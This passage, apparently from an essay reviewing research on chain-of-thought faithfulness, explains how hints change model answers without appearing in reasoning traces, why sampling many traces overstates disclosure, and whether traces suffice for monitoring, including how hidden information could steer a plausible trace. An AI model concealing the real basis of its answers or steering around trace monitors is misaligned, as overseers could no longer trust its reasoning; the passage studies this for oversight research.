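To test this, they separated two ways in which a hint can change an answer. In the temple-mound example, the professor's opinion could raise the probability of B directly, or it could change the trace, which then leads the model to B. The effect through the trace is

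P(B | question, trace written with the hint) − P(B | question, original trace)

The question contains no hint in either term, so only the trace differs. Suppose the probability of B is 0.05 with the original trace and 0.45 with the other. The other trace then raises the probability by 0.40, even if it never mentions a professor. With the professor hint, this effect was clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three tests, so the traces helped produce the answers. But someone reading a trace that doesn't mention the professor would still not learn about the hint, which they would need to know about to discount the answer.

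Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one small Google model with the professor hint, the figure approached 90 percent with 16 attempts. They take this as a sign that single traces are merely incomplete. But the figure rises with more attempts for the same reason that pass@N does. If each trace had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent, while a user normally sees one trace. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts hardly raised the figure for the small models.

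In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, asked whether traces contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Its experiments suggest that they might. METR recommends thinking of a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model plan and remember intermediate results. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* adds that hidden information can sway a series of small choices in a plausible trace, but that a model would struggle to carry out a complex scheme this way without writing some of it down.

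The early experiments give this view some support, since the model relied most on its trace for algebra problems that it could rarely solve without one. A trace should therefore be most informative when the model can't do the task without writing one. But Lanham and colleagues' comparison of model sizes suggests that there will be fewer such tasks as models become more capable.
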